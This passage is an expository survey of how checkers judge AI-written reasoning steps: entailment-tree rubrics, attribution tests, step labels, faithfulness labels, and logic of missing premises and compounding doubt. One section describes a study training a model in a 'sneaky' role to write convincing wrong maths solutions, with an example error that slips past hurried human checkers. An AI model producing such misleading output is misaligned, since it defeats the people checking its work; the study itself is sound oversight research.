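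The rubric borrows three criteria from informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed them in 1977, and informal logicians use them in place of deductive validity. A premise is relevant if its truth makes a difference to whether the conclusion is true. "Birds have wings" is relevant to "Birds can fly", while "The earth has oxygen" is barely relevant, even though birds need to breathe. A premise is acceptable if it deserves belief, and for science questions Weir and colleagues take this to mean that it is true. Premises are sufficient if they provide all the grounds a person needs to reasonably believe the conclusion.

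Blair called sufficiency "a placeholder" for whatever standard suits the situation, so the three criteria do not settle how much a step may leave out. Weir and colleagues tried to settle this with detailed rules, and they added a fourth criterion, redundancy. A redundant premise adds nothing once the other premises are present, whereas an irrelevant one adds nothing even alone. They care about redundancy because their program has to find support for every premise, and proving the same thing twice wastes effort.

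Annotators give each premise a score from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance and redundancy. A 5 is always good, so a 5 for redundancy means that the premise is entirely new information. They then score the sufficiency of the whole step from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as a pass. A list of 33 questions guides them, and most of the questions about sufficiency fix that score or cap it. These are some of the rules for science questions:

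| What the annotator finds | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|
| The premises contradict the conclusion | 1 |
| A premise restates the conclusion | 2 at most |
| The reasoning contains a logical error | 2 at most |
| The step has two or more of these faults: a redundant premise, a false one, an irrelevant one, missing information | 2 at most |
| A premise scores 2 or less for factuality or relevance | 3 at most |
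| The step leaves out something a ten-year-old would not work out | 3 at most |
| The step leaves out only something a ten-year-old would work out | 4 at most |
| Two premises fully support the conclusion and a third is redundant | 4 |

The researchers wrote a slightly different rubric for HotpotQA, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia. It leaves out the factuality score because annotators could not be expected to know facts such as an actor's year of birth.

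### The Grand Canyon example

One science question asks which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The hypothesis is that erosion does, which is correct. A language model offered three premises, which received these scores:

| Premise, slightly reworded | Factuality | Relevance | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Grand Canyon's landscape has changed by becoming wider, among other things | 5 | 5 | 5 |
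| Erosion can change a landscape | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The Grand Canyon is a landscape | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The step failed because it scored 2 for sufficiency. All three premises are true, but they show only that erosion could have widened the canyon. An earthquake could have pulled the walls apart instead. A reader who remembers school geography will probably accept the conclusion anyway from background knowledge, just as readers of the space capsule text already knew the year of the first moon landing.

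The two faults listed in the published explanation are missing information and a redundant premise. The second doesn't fit the scores, since the third premise received 5 for redundancy and lost points only for relevance. The verdict is still right, because another rule caps the score at 2 when a conclusion assumes an effect that the premises do not link to its cause.

The writer can't repair the step by adding "Erosion made the Grand Canyon wide", because a premise that restates the conclusion also caps the score at 2. The writer needs an independent reason, such as that rain and streams have worn away the canyon's walls and that this kind of wear is erosion. This rule blocks repairs that can make a formal proof succeed without adding support for the conclusion.

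The repaired step would still not strictly show that erosion is the *best* explanation, since folding might have widened the canyon more. Under the rubric, annotators should ignore "best" if the premises don't mention the other answers. The writer then doesn't need to rule out every alternative, but in other arguments the comparison may be the main claim.

### How well the annotators agreed

Four of the researchers annotated about 1,000 steps, with two of them judging each step. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had proposed the premises, some for correct answers, some for wrong ones, and some for intermediate statements. Weir and colleagues compared their own agreement, before any discussion of disputed steps, with the agreement in the two earlier sets of crowd judgments:

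| | RDTE | Entailer data | GPT-3 data, before BaRDa's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreements. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement and Dₑ is the rate expected by chance. The RDTE annotators disagreed on 21% of the steps. Their alpha of 0.53 means that they disagreed 47% as often as expected by chance, which implies a chance rate of about 45%.

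The difference in raw agreement probably exaggerates the advantage over the GPT-3 data. By the same calculation, chance disagreement for those data would be about 57%, but it can't exceed 50% when there are only two possible answers. The figures must therefore include other answers, probably "it depends" or "unsure", which gave the workers more ways to disagree. Alpha corrects for this, and the RDTE annotators still agreed much more by that measure. An earlier draft swaps the raw figures of 70% and 61% between the two crowdsourced datasets, so it is less clear which of them was more consistent.

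It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the rubric. The RDTE annotators had written it and practised on examples together, and one of them judged every step. The crowd workers had only read the instructions. Weir and colleagues did not test how well crowd workers would agree using the rubric, or how well the researchers would agree on the simpler question. The results show that a small team can apply the rubric fairly consistently, but they don't show that someone new to it would reach the same verdicts.

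The rubric makes disagreements easier to settle. Weir and colleagues found that nearly all of theirs came from mistakes, such as overlooking one of the conditions, which annotators can correct by rechecking the rubric. Annotators who disagree about what a person would "reasonably conclude" have no such list of conditions to check.

### What the language models' steps got wrong

Only 27% of the steps passed. In 49%, at least one premise was irrelevant by the annotators' scores, and in 36% at least one was redundant. Among the steps with a factuality score, 28% had a false premise. These shares overlap because a step can have several faults.

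The researchers deliberately included arguments for wrong answers, so the 27% doesn't estimate how often the models reasoned well in ordinary use. It also isn't the share that meets the strict standard, since a premise can be irrelevant without making the conclusion less certain.

None of the arguments for wrong science answers passed. Weir and colleagues take this as evidence that the rubric catches faulty arguments systematically. But school science questions are easy for an adult, and an annotator who knows an answer is wrong will keep looking until she finds the fault. She wouldn't have this advantage if she couldn't judge the argument's conclusion independently.

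The worked examples that the researchers gave GPT-4 to imitate are less consistent. In one set, the hypothesis is that natural selection cannot occur without competition for unlimited resources, which is a wrong answer. Several arguments for it use only true premises about competition and never explain why the resources must be unlimited. For this gap, one argument scored 2, another 3 and another 4. The argument that scored 4 would pass, so a false conclusion would be judged to follow from true premises. The arguments' other scores differ slightly, but the one that would pass also had a partly redundant premise, which should have counted against it.

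### Why false acceptances counted for more

Weir and colleagues wanted the rubric for TREEWISE, a program that builds entailment trees from a source such as Wikipedia. The program first searches for a document that entails the hypothesis. If it finds none, a language model generates about 40 sets of premises, and a filter discards those that would not support the hypothesis. The program then tries to prove the remaining premises in the same way.

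If the filter rejects a good step, another of the 40 may do just as well. If it accepts a bad one, the program spends time proving premises that don't support the hypothesis, and may end with a complete tree for a wrong answer. The researchers therefore gave more weight to precision, the share of accepted steps that deserve to pass, than to recall, the share of good steps that the filter accepts. They combined the two in a score called F₀.₅:

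F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A filter with a precision of 80% and a recall of 40% scores 67%. If the two figures are reversed, it scores only 44%.

A person checking a finished argument doesn't have 39 other versions to choose from, so a false rejection may do her more harm. But the harm is usually small if she can ask the AI system to rewrite the step. A false acceptance can affect every later step that relies on the conclusion.

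In 2024, the researchers tested several filters against their own verdicts. On the science steps, the results included:

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked the BaRDa question | 40% | 72% | 44% |
| GPT-4, given the rubric and examples | 55% | 90% | 59% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-4's rubric scores | 68% | 57% | 66% |

The rubric made GPT-4 more precise, but nearly half of the steps GPT-4 accepted should still have failed, even though the researchers counted only scores of 5 as passes. The smaller RoBERTa model beat GPT-4 by accepting fewer steps. These figures are mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced the GPT models from 2023.

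### Better answers and better trees

To see whether a stricter filter helped, Weir and colleagues ran TREEWISE with filters trained on GPT-4's rubric scores and again with filters that had no such training:

| Questions and source of facts | Correct answers, without and with rubric training | Tree score, without and with rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| School science, collection of science facts | 72.8%, 79.2% | 71.6, 75.2 |
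| School science, Wikipedia | 69.0%, 73.2% | 71.9, 74.7 |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 46.1%, 51.3% | 62.9, 66.6 |

Accuracy rose by four to six points in each test. With 340 science questions and 419 from HotpotQA, gains of this size could partly be luck, but they were consistent across the tests. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about two points in one of the simpler tree-building programs the researchers also tried.

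The tree scores are weaker evidence because GPT-4 graded every step by the rubric, and the new filters had learned from GPT-4's rubric scores. Part of the improvement may come from the filters learning to select steps that GPT-4 scores highly. GPT-4's judgments also matched those of the human annotators only moderately. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two judges put all the steps in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, was 0.61 for science and 0.44 for HotpotQA.

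Each tree received the score of its worst step, on the principle that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. This is reasonable if a single bad step ruins the argument, but it does not account for small doubts adding up. A tree with ten slightly doubtful steps gets the same score as a tree with one. Tafjord and colleagues had instead multiplied the scores of a step and its premises. Under their method, a chain of ten steps that each scored 0.95, with no other source of doubt, would score about 0.60.

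Later researchers have worked on building better trees as well as judging steps. *Natural Logic at the Core* (2025) reported large improvements on EntailmentBank from rewarding a model for steps that fit natural logic, a system of inference that works directly on ordinary sentences. *From Sentences to Proof Trees* (Gupta, 2026) found that a model trained to write proofs did better on the same data than models that were only prompted, whatever the prompting strategy. Neither result shows how well current models apply the RDTE rubric.

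Some recent methods assess the criteria separately. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) has a model judge whether a step's premises entail its conclusion, and asks separately whether the step is a single, indivisible inference. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, also lists validity and utility as different criteria. By contrast, *SAFE* (2026) has the model check that a step is useful and relevant before checking its logic.

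### Between the two standards

The rubric is more lenient about missing premises than the strict standard, since a step can pass with "minor missing information that does not affect lay reasoning". The prompt for GPT-4 required "strict entailment" but also allowed a score of 4 for slight gaps, and these two instructions do not quite agree.

In other ways the rubric is harsher. One of GPT-4's examples, which scored 5, concludes that the Moon and Earth are two objects because each is an object. Another version added the true premise that two objects can exert gravitational force on each other, and scored 3. A strict checker wouldn't lower the score for the added premise, because extra information never undoes a strict entailment. She might object to both versions, since neither states that the Moon and the Earth are different things. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are each an object,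 but they are the same object, Venus.

The rule against restating the conclusion also fails steps that are certain to be valid. An argument that a suit of armour conducts electricity scored 2 because that statement was also one of its premises. The score makes sense for an explanation, since the premise gives no new reason to believe the conclusion. But a checker who only wants to know whether a step could introduce an error should pass it and look at where the premise came from.

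A false premise causes the same difficulty. On science questions, an otherwise perfect step scores 3 if one of its premises is false, even though the inference is not at fault. A checker who sees only the final score can't tell whether to correct a fact or look for a missing one.

The rubric is also stricter than the typical-reader standard about conclusions that are only likely. In one HotpotQA step, the premises are that Ordos City is mostly rural and that mostly rural areas in China are often in the west, and the conclusion is that Ordos City is in western China. Some readers would think this likely enough, but the step scored 2. Tafjord and colleagues give a similar example with a plainly false conclusion. Seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a kind of fruit, so their program inferred that seeds are often found inside a strawberry.

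GPT-4 accepted 58% of the BaRDa steps labelled valid when it used the rubric, with scores of 4 and 5 counted as passes, and 85% when it was asked BaRDa's own question. Much of this difference may arise because about a third of the valid steps contain a false statement, which lowers their score under the rubric. The drop therefore doesn't show that the rubric made GPT-4 much stricter about reasoning.

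Whether a step scores 3 or 4 depends on whether a ten-year-old would fill the gap. This is the typical-reader standard applied to a particular reader. Korman and colleagues had already made their definition relative to a group of readers. Naming the reader makes the standard more definite, but annotators still have to guess what a ten-year-old knows. In another example for GPT-4, an argument about armour left out only that a suit of armour is made of metal. Most ten-year-olds surely know this, but the argument scored 3.

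Ten-year-olds may be the wrong readers to assume for other subjects. Weir and colleagues accept that sufficiency depends on the domain, and they needed long discussions to decide what it meant for just two kinds of question. Later that year, *From Models to Microtheories* (Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2024) applied TREEWISE to questions from medical licensing exams, using its existing ChatGPT filter. The original filters were trained on school science and HotpotQA. There is no obvious reason to expect a filter trained to judge how much an explanation of magnets may leave out to do the same for a diagnosis.

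## What people who check AI output are told to accept

Other teams have given their checkers much shorter instructions than the RDTE rubric, so a lot depends on words such as "supported" and "reasonable".

### The "according to" test

Some checkers judge whether a source supports what an AI system has written, such as a summary of a news article. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021; later published in *Computational Linguistics*) proposed a standard for this called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Under AIS, a statement s, read as of a given time, is attributable to the parts of the source that the system cites (P) if and only if "a generic hearer will, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm" the sentence "According to P, s".

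Annotators judge a statement in a form that makes sense without the conversation around it. "He was 25 years old" doesn't make sense alone, so they judge what it means in context, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". If the source says that Harrison was born in February 1943 and the album came out in November 1968, the statement passes, even though the reader has to work out his age from the dates.

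Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad worked on the main study, and five judged each item. In the first stage they saw the AI system's text without the source and said whether they could understand all of it. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source because readers who can see it may use it to make sense of vague wording. In the second stage the annotators saw the source and said whether it fully supported all the information in the text. They had to ignore whether the source was trustworthy.

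Rashkin and colleagues use a typical-reader standard, in which a statement passes if an ordinary hearer would agree with it. Their definition doesn't specify how confident the hearer must be. They say that annotators should apply the test strictly, without making assumptions beyond the text. But they also told annotators repeatedly to "use your best judgment", and to consider whether the source's author would find the statement accurate.

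The test is still narrower than the RTE definition, because "according to" draws attention to what is in the source. Most readers of a note about Priya's kettle and teabags will infer that she made tea, but many would hesitate to say "According to the note, Priya made tea". In one example from the instructions, the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, and the AI system's output has "late 1904". The statement fails even though the subway did open in October 1904.

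The annotators agreed with each other more often than with two of the researchers, who judged 50 examples of each of two kinds as experts:

| Material | Two annotators agreed | Alpha | Annotators agreed with experts | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 89% | 0.69 | 86% | 0.61 |
| Answers to questions | 89% | 0.76 | 78% | 0.54 |
| Conversation based on Wikipedia | 88% | 0.79 | not tested | |
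| Descriptions of tables | 92% | 0.74 | not tested | |

Where the two groups differed, the annotators were usually more lenient. For example, they accepted a statement about John Mayer's charity when he appeared in the source only as "Mayer". The annotators sometimes disagreed with each other about such cases. Three of the five rejected an answer that named Ann Veneman when she appeared in the source only as "she" and "Veneman".

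A lot of ordinary human writing also fails the test. Among the news summaries that annotators could understand, 54% of those based on journalists' own highlights passed, compared with 99% of those made by a program that copied sentences from the article. One journalist had added that the football club Blackpool were bottom of their division, which the article didn't mention but many of its readers would have known. Rashkin and colleagues let users of the standard decide how much added information of this kind to allow.

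### Step labels in PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in maths solutions written by a language model. They used this dataset, PRM800K, to train another model to recognise good steps.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" describes a step labeled positive as "correct and reasonable" and one labeled negative as incorrect or unreasonable. A neutral step is ambiguous, perhaps because it is subtly misleading, or valid but a poor suggestion. The paper's appendix defines the labels differently. A neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress, and every other step is negative. A subtly misleading step is therefore neutral by the first description but probably negative by the appendix's.

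Under the labellers' instructions for the main phase, verifying a step should take no more than about 30 seconds. A labeller who felt she needed pencil and paper had to mark the step as bad, because the model had not explained it well enough. A good step also had to be something "a smart human might try".

One example in the instructions is a solution to the equation x² + x = 0. The first step, rewriting the equation as x(x + 1) = 0, is good. The second step, dividing by x to get x + 1 = 0 if x is not 0, is good or perhaps neutral, since it leaves the reader wondering what happens if x is 0. The final answer, x = −1, is bad because the solution omits that case. A strict checker would also accept the first two steps and reject the third.

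The wording relies on what a capable reader could judge in 30 seconds, which is close to the justified-reader standard. It rules out a jump from a set of axioms to a distant theorem, since nobody could verify that so quickly. But a negative label doesn't show that a step fails to follow, because a valid step also gets one if it is hard to verify or leads to an obvious dead end.

Unlike most checkers, the labellers saw the correct final answer. Only 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached it, so the labellers usually knew there was a mistake to find. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

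### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, gave checkers only 45 seconds for a whole solution. They had trained a language model to write solutions that a smaller model would rate as convincing, rewarding correct ones in a helpful role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. They wanted to know whether people would also find the helpful solutions easier to check.

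In the main trial, 75 contractors gave 15,983 verdicts on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. They couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. They were told to judge the whole solution, be lenient about language, and guess from what they had read if time ran out. In the sample task, a pink frog weighs the same as a green toad, and the solution argues from the claim that "the pink frog is a green toad". The claim is absurd, but the intended meaning is clear and the final total is right, so a lenient checker would accept the solution.

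As training in the helpful role progressed, the contractors judged the model's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well as they had with solutions from the untrained model, which solved far fewer problems. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, it solved the most problems, but its solutions became so strange that the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. The paper shows these accuracies in graphs without stating the figures.

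The evidence on misleading solutions is weaker. Only ten contractors saw them, in an earlier pilot with a one-minute limit. They judged a fairly high share correctly, but their accuracy fell as the sneaky role improved. They also saw solutions from the training rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

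In one misleading solution, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution correctly divides 1,150 by 400 but gives the result as 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875. As a result, they would buy four gallons when three are enough, and each would pay $100 instead of $75. The other steps are correct, so a reader who checks only whether the method makes sense will accept the answer.

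The main trial suggests that hurried checkers depend heavily on how a solution reads, since their accuracy changed with the model's writing style. It doesn't show how much they relied on a general impression, because no group had unlimited time or instructions to test each step. Scoring was also based on final answers, so a contractor who rejected a right answer because of a bad step would have lost credit. School maths also leaves little room for disputes about missing premises, and the error about the paint, for example, is an error by any standard.

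### Longer checks and automatic labels

Later instructions for checking harder maths are much stricter. *Hard2Verify* (2025) employed 52 people to grade AI solutions to open-ended problems, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They could accept a step only if it followed logically from earlier correct steps. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed.

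These graders also had to mark a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even when its own logic was sound. From these marks, a reader can see which conclusions to distrust but not which inferences are faulty.

Standards also differ on true steps that the writer has not justified. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model to find the first unjustified step in a written proof. ProcessBench, a test of the same skill, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. At three successive points in training, the model flagged a step earlier than ProcessBench's official error in 158, 236 and 379 cases. The researchers think the difference in rules explains most of the gap, but they have not examined the early flags to check.

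Their training labels come from translating each step into Lean, which introduces errors of its own. One step used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The translation referred to this fact in a form that Lean's library didn't accept, so the system labelled this sound step as a misapplied theorem.

Language models now do some of this labelling from written rubrics. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a model labelled the steps of a system that answers questions by searching for documents. The researchers checked 50 of the system's step-by-step answers by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. A second model then applied the same rubric to 500 samples. Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the rubric asked whether the step added "new useful information". That criterion mixes usefulness with logic, as some of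 the PRM800K labels do, and *PRO-Step* attributes the low agreement to how subjective usefulness is.

### Reasonable additions to a source

A summary can add something that the source doesn't state but any informed reader would accept. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of labelled AI summaries, calls such an addition "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it and readers find it "acceptable or welcomed". Other unsupported additions are "unwanted", and doubtful cases are "questionable". A strict checker would object to including logical reasoning, since a statement that follows from the source by logic alone needs no outside support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which uses the same labels to test AI judges, mentions only world knowledge when describing benign additions.

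Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, found these definitions too vague. They also criticised the "generic hearer" of the AIS definition, because real annotators know different things. In their example, a news article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. An AI summary says that he won the Masters six times, which follows only for readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket.

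Ding and colleagues therefore gave such sentences a separate label. A sentence is supported if the document entails it. It is "Out-Dependent" if the document entails it only when combined with facts from outside the document. If it is neither of these and the document doesn't contradict it, it is fabricated. Annotators who chose Out-Dependent had to link to a reliable web page, in effect recording the missing premise.

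Two graduate students applied these labels to 2,044 sentences from AI summaries:

| Label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Supported, with everything stated explicitly | 61% |
| Supported, but partly implicit | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | 9% |
| Fabricated or contradicted by the document | 15% |
| Ambiguous | under 1% |

How a checker treats doubtful sentences can affect the failure rate more than the number of plain errors she finds. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were fabricated or contradicted, and another 16% were doubtful, meaning Out-Dependent or ambiguous. A checker would therefore fail 6% of the sentences if she accepted all the doubtful ones and 22% if she rejected them.

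The 9% is not quite the share of reasonable but unstated inferences. By the formal definition, any true fact counts as Out-Dependent, even if the document contributes nothing to it. But a merely likely inference, such as that Priya made tea, counts as fabricated because no fact about the world guarantees it.

The category of supported sentences also includes some that the document does not strictly entail, although the symbol ⊨ usually means strict entailment. Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of how people use language as part of the document, so "Some soldiers were killed" would presumably support "Not all the soldiers were killed". They also let a summary state a claim as fact if the document attributes it to a clear source. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis had treated that inference as an error.

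*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reached a similar figure for doubtful cases in older fact-checking datasets. Its researchers used language models to pick out suspicious examples from 1,749, then inspected 344 by hand. They judged 159 ambiguous, or 9% of the total, and another 117 mislabelled. The true share of ambiguous examples could be higher, since they didn't inspect the rest. The five inspectors initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples.

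Instructions from 2026 still differ on how to treat reasonable additions to the source. For *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026), ten students scored AI-written podcast dialogue from 1 to 5. A 5 required explicit support for everything, while a 4 allowed "only very minor inferences". *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives a language model a stricter rule for judging summaries. The source must directly support or "trivially" entail every claim, and the model must reject a sentence when in doubt. Read literally, this rule excludes valid inferences that take some work to see.

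| Instructions | Who applied them | Treatment of a reasonable but unstated inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Trained annotators | Passes if a hearer would say "according to the source" |
| *FaithBench* | Human annotators | Counts as a benign addition |
| Ding and colleagues | Two graduate students | Gets its own label if outside facts complete it |
| *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* | Ten students | Scores 4 out of 5 if very minor |
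| *Averaging Bias* | A language model | Fails |

Strict wording may not make a model judge strictly, just as it often failed to with people in the belief-bias experiments. Ding and colleagues gave their definitions to five language models, including GPT-5, and asked them to label the same sentences. All five missed most of the Out-Dependent ones, usually by labeling them as supported. When GPT-5 was also given the web pages that the annotators had cited, its Out-Dependent labels were more often correct, but it didn't identify more of these sentences.

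## One argument checked step by step under each standard

Suppose an AI system has a short source: an inspector said that a plant was allowed to release solvent in May, and in June the council tested some wells downstream and found solvent in them. The system concludes, in five steps, that the plant contaminated the wells.

| Step | Strict standard | Typical-reader standard | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|---|
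| 1. The plant was allowed to release solvent in May | Fails | Passes | What the inspector said is true |
| 2. The plant released solvent in May | Fails | Probably passes | The plant used every permission it had in May |
| 3. The solvent reached the river | Fails | Probably passes | The plant releases solvent only through a pipe that empties into the river |
| 4. The council did not test all the wells | Fails | Passes | The source would have had "all" instead of "some" if the council had tested them all |
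| 5. The plant contaminated the wells | Fails | Doubtful | Any solvent that reaches the river seeps into the wells downstream |

Nobody has shown this argument to a panel of readers, so the typical-reader verdicts are guesses. Most people would take an inspector's word about a permit, and would expect a company permitted to release solvent to do so. The experts who re-examined the RTE-3 labels listed both kinds of inference as errors. The step to the river relies on the word "downstream", which suggests that the plant is beside a river, but the plant could have released the solvent into the air.

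"Some wells" carries the implicature that the council did not test all the wells. No later step depends on this claim, so a strict checker can cross it out without weakening the conclusion. But it affects how she should read the final step. If "the wells" there means every well downstream, the AI system has drawn a conclusion that covers wells that, by its own account, nobody tested.

The final step is also the weakest under the typical-reader standard. A reader who has just accepted that the solvent reached the river will probably connect it with the solvent in the wells. But the wells may already have contained solvent in April. The June tests are some evidence that river water seeps into the wells, but a leaking tank at a nearby dry cleaner would have produced the same result.

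All five steps fail the strict standard, but knowing that doesn't help the writer much until the checker names the missing premises. The plant's records could show what it was allowed to release and where its pipe leads, while a geologist might need months to find out whether river water reaches the wells.

### Adding "if the premises, then the conclusion"

A checker can make any step strictly valid by adding a premise, even if she knows nothing about plants or rivers. For the second step, she adds "If the plant was allowed to release solvent in May, it released solvent in May." The plant did release solvent in every situation where this premise is true and the release was allowed. She could validly conclude that the moon is made of cheese in the same way, by adding "If the plant was allowed to release solvent in May, the moon is made of cheese."

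The philosopher Trudy Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, calls a premise of this form the associated conditional. She discusses a textbook by Stephen Thomas that teaches students to add premises until an argument is valid. Thomas writes that any doubt about the inferences is then "driven back onto" the premises. Govier replies that the associated conditional only repeats the original inference. A checker who can judge whether the conditional is true could have judged the step directly, and writing it down doesn't help a checker who can't.

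Some philosophers object to treating the conditional as a premise, citing a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A reader could accept both the conditional and the premise that the plant was allowed to release solvent, yet still demand a further premise, that the conclusion follows from these two. If the writer supplies it, the reader can demand another, and so on forever. Bermejo-Luque (2020), in *What is Wrong with Deductivism?*, accepts the reply that this regress doesn't prevent anyone from using the conditional to set out an argument. A strict checker can stop after adding the conditional once, because the step is then valid.

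A more general premise gives the checker more to investigate. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010) contrasts the bare conditional, or "logical minimum", with a more informative premise that two argumentation theorists call the "pragmatic optimum". If the premise is "The plant used every permission it had in May", the checker can compare it with the plant's other permits. But it may commit the writer to more than he meant. If the plant left a permit for burning waste unused, the general premise is false, although the plant may still have released the solvent. Govier raises the same problem about general premises.

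Filling every gap can also make an argument very long. In one of Govier's examples, two historians argue that common sense was different in Voltaire's time because the chemist Lavoisier helped to create our common-sense ideas about matter. She adds three premises, including that Lavoisier had not yet done this in Voltaire's time, and says that even these may not be enough. A checker needs to decide which missing premises to write down, and the obvious ones to start with are those that could plausibly be false.

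Sometimes the writer only meant that the conclusion was likely. Bermejo-Luque imagines someone who sees John's car in front of his home and concludes that he is at home. The argument is good if she means that he is presumably at home, but bad if she means that he must be. With the premise "if his car is there, he is presumably at home", it follows strictly that he is presumably at home. Later steps then have to keep the qualification, as with the raffle.

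### Doubt in a chain of strict steps

Strict steps preserve truth over any length. If the source is accurate and the missing premises are true, the plant contaminated the wells, and this would be just as certain if the argument had 500 steps. The premises may be doubtful, however, and the philosopher Ernest Adams studied how much of that doubt reaches the conclusion. He defined the uncertainty of a sentence, U, as the probability that it is false. For any strictly valid argument with n premises,

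U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n).

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that the conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with first establishing this, in 1966.

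If ten premises are each 95% likely, their uncertainties add up to 50%, so they guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely. With twenty such premises, the conclusion has no guaranteed minimum likelihood. In the solvent argument, the conclusion depends on four of the missing premises. If each is 90% likely, the guaranteed minimum is 60%, although a checker who considered the premises one at a time might have accepted them all.

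The actual probability is often higher than the guaranteed 50%. If ten premises are independent and each is 95% likely, they are all true about 60% of the time. If they all rest on the word of one inspector who is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them, they are all true 95% of the time. The probability falls to 50% only if no two premises are ever false together.

Extra evidence doesn't have to make a conclusion more doubtful. Adams and Howard Levine proved a tighter limit on the conclusion's uncertainty, which leaves out unnecessary premises and counts only part of the uncertainty of a premise that has a substitute. Suppose the checker has both the inspector's statement and a copy of the permit, each 90% likely to be right, and either would be enough. Only half of each one's 10% uncertainty counts, so together they add at most 10% to the doubt about the conclusion, not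 20%.

All of this assumes that the steps are valid, but a checker can make mistakes. Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, imagines someone who starts from one justified belief and makes an enormous number of simple, correct deductions. Schechter argues that this person should suspect a mistake somewhere and not believe the conclusion. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that the checker missed, the chance that all are sound is only about 37%. The checker can improve these odds by checking again. *Justification and the Growth of Error* argues that proof-checking and filling gaps can make a conclusion more reliable even though they add steps.

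### Doubt in a chain of likely steps

A chain of likely steps can also have a guaranteed minimum probability of being true throughout, if the checker judges each step given everything before it. If each step is 95% likely to be true given the source and all the earlier steps, the chance that ten steps are all true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For twenty steps it is about 36%. Scoring the argument by its weakest step would give 95% in both cases.

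The final conclusion can be true even if an earlier step is false. The plant might have contaminated the wells without permission, for example. Pfeifer (2019), in *Probability Logic*, gives exact limits for a chain of two steps from A to B to C. If B has probability x given A, and C has probability y given both A and B, then

xy ≤ P(C given A) ≤ xy + 1 − x.

When x and y are both 95%, C is between about 90% and 95% likely.

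The minimum disappears if the checker judges each step only on its own premises. Suppose Pip is a penguin. It follows that Pip is a bird. Most birds can fly, so a reader who knows only that Pip is a bird would infer that Pip can fly. Both steps pass the typical-reader standard, but penguins can't fly. The checker asked how likely a bird is to fly, but she needed to ask how likely a penguin is to fly. Korman and colleagues denied that textual entailment is transitive because a reader may be unable to see that a distant theorem follows from the axioms. The failure here is worse because the conclusion is false.

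In Pfeifer's terms, the probabilities of B given A and of C given B don't limit the probability of C given A, which can be anything from 0 to 1. *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities* (2015) notes that this holds even when both known probabilities are 1. For example, suppose a computer picks a point at random on a line. If it picks the exact midpoint, it has certainly picked a point on the line. If it picks a point on the line, the probability that the point isn't the midpoint is 1, since there are infinitely many others. But we can't conclude that if it picks the midpoint, it has probably not picked the midpoint.

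Pfeifer reports experiments suggesting that people treat such problems as if the probability of C already took A into account, presumably because of how people normally communicate. This is sensible in conversation, because a friend who knew that Pip was a penguin wouldn't offer "Pip is a bird" as a reason to think that Pip could fly. Giving an AI system's argument the same benefit of the doubt is riskier, because the checker is trying to find out, among other things, whether the system took the earlier information into account.

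Under the strict standard, a checker who sees one step at a time needs only that step and its premises, because nothing elsewhere in the argument can undo a strict entailment. Under the typical-reader standard, she also needs the source and everything the writer has established so far, because that context can change what a typical reader would infer. For example, if the plant was closed for repairs throughout May according to the source, a checker who saw only the step "The plant was allowed to release solvent, so it did" would miss a reason to doubt it.

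### Automated checks of one step at a time

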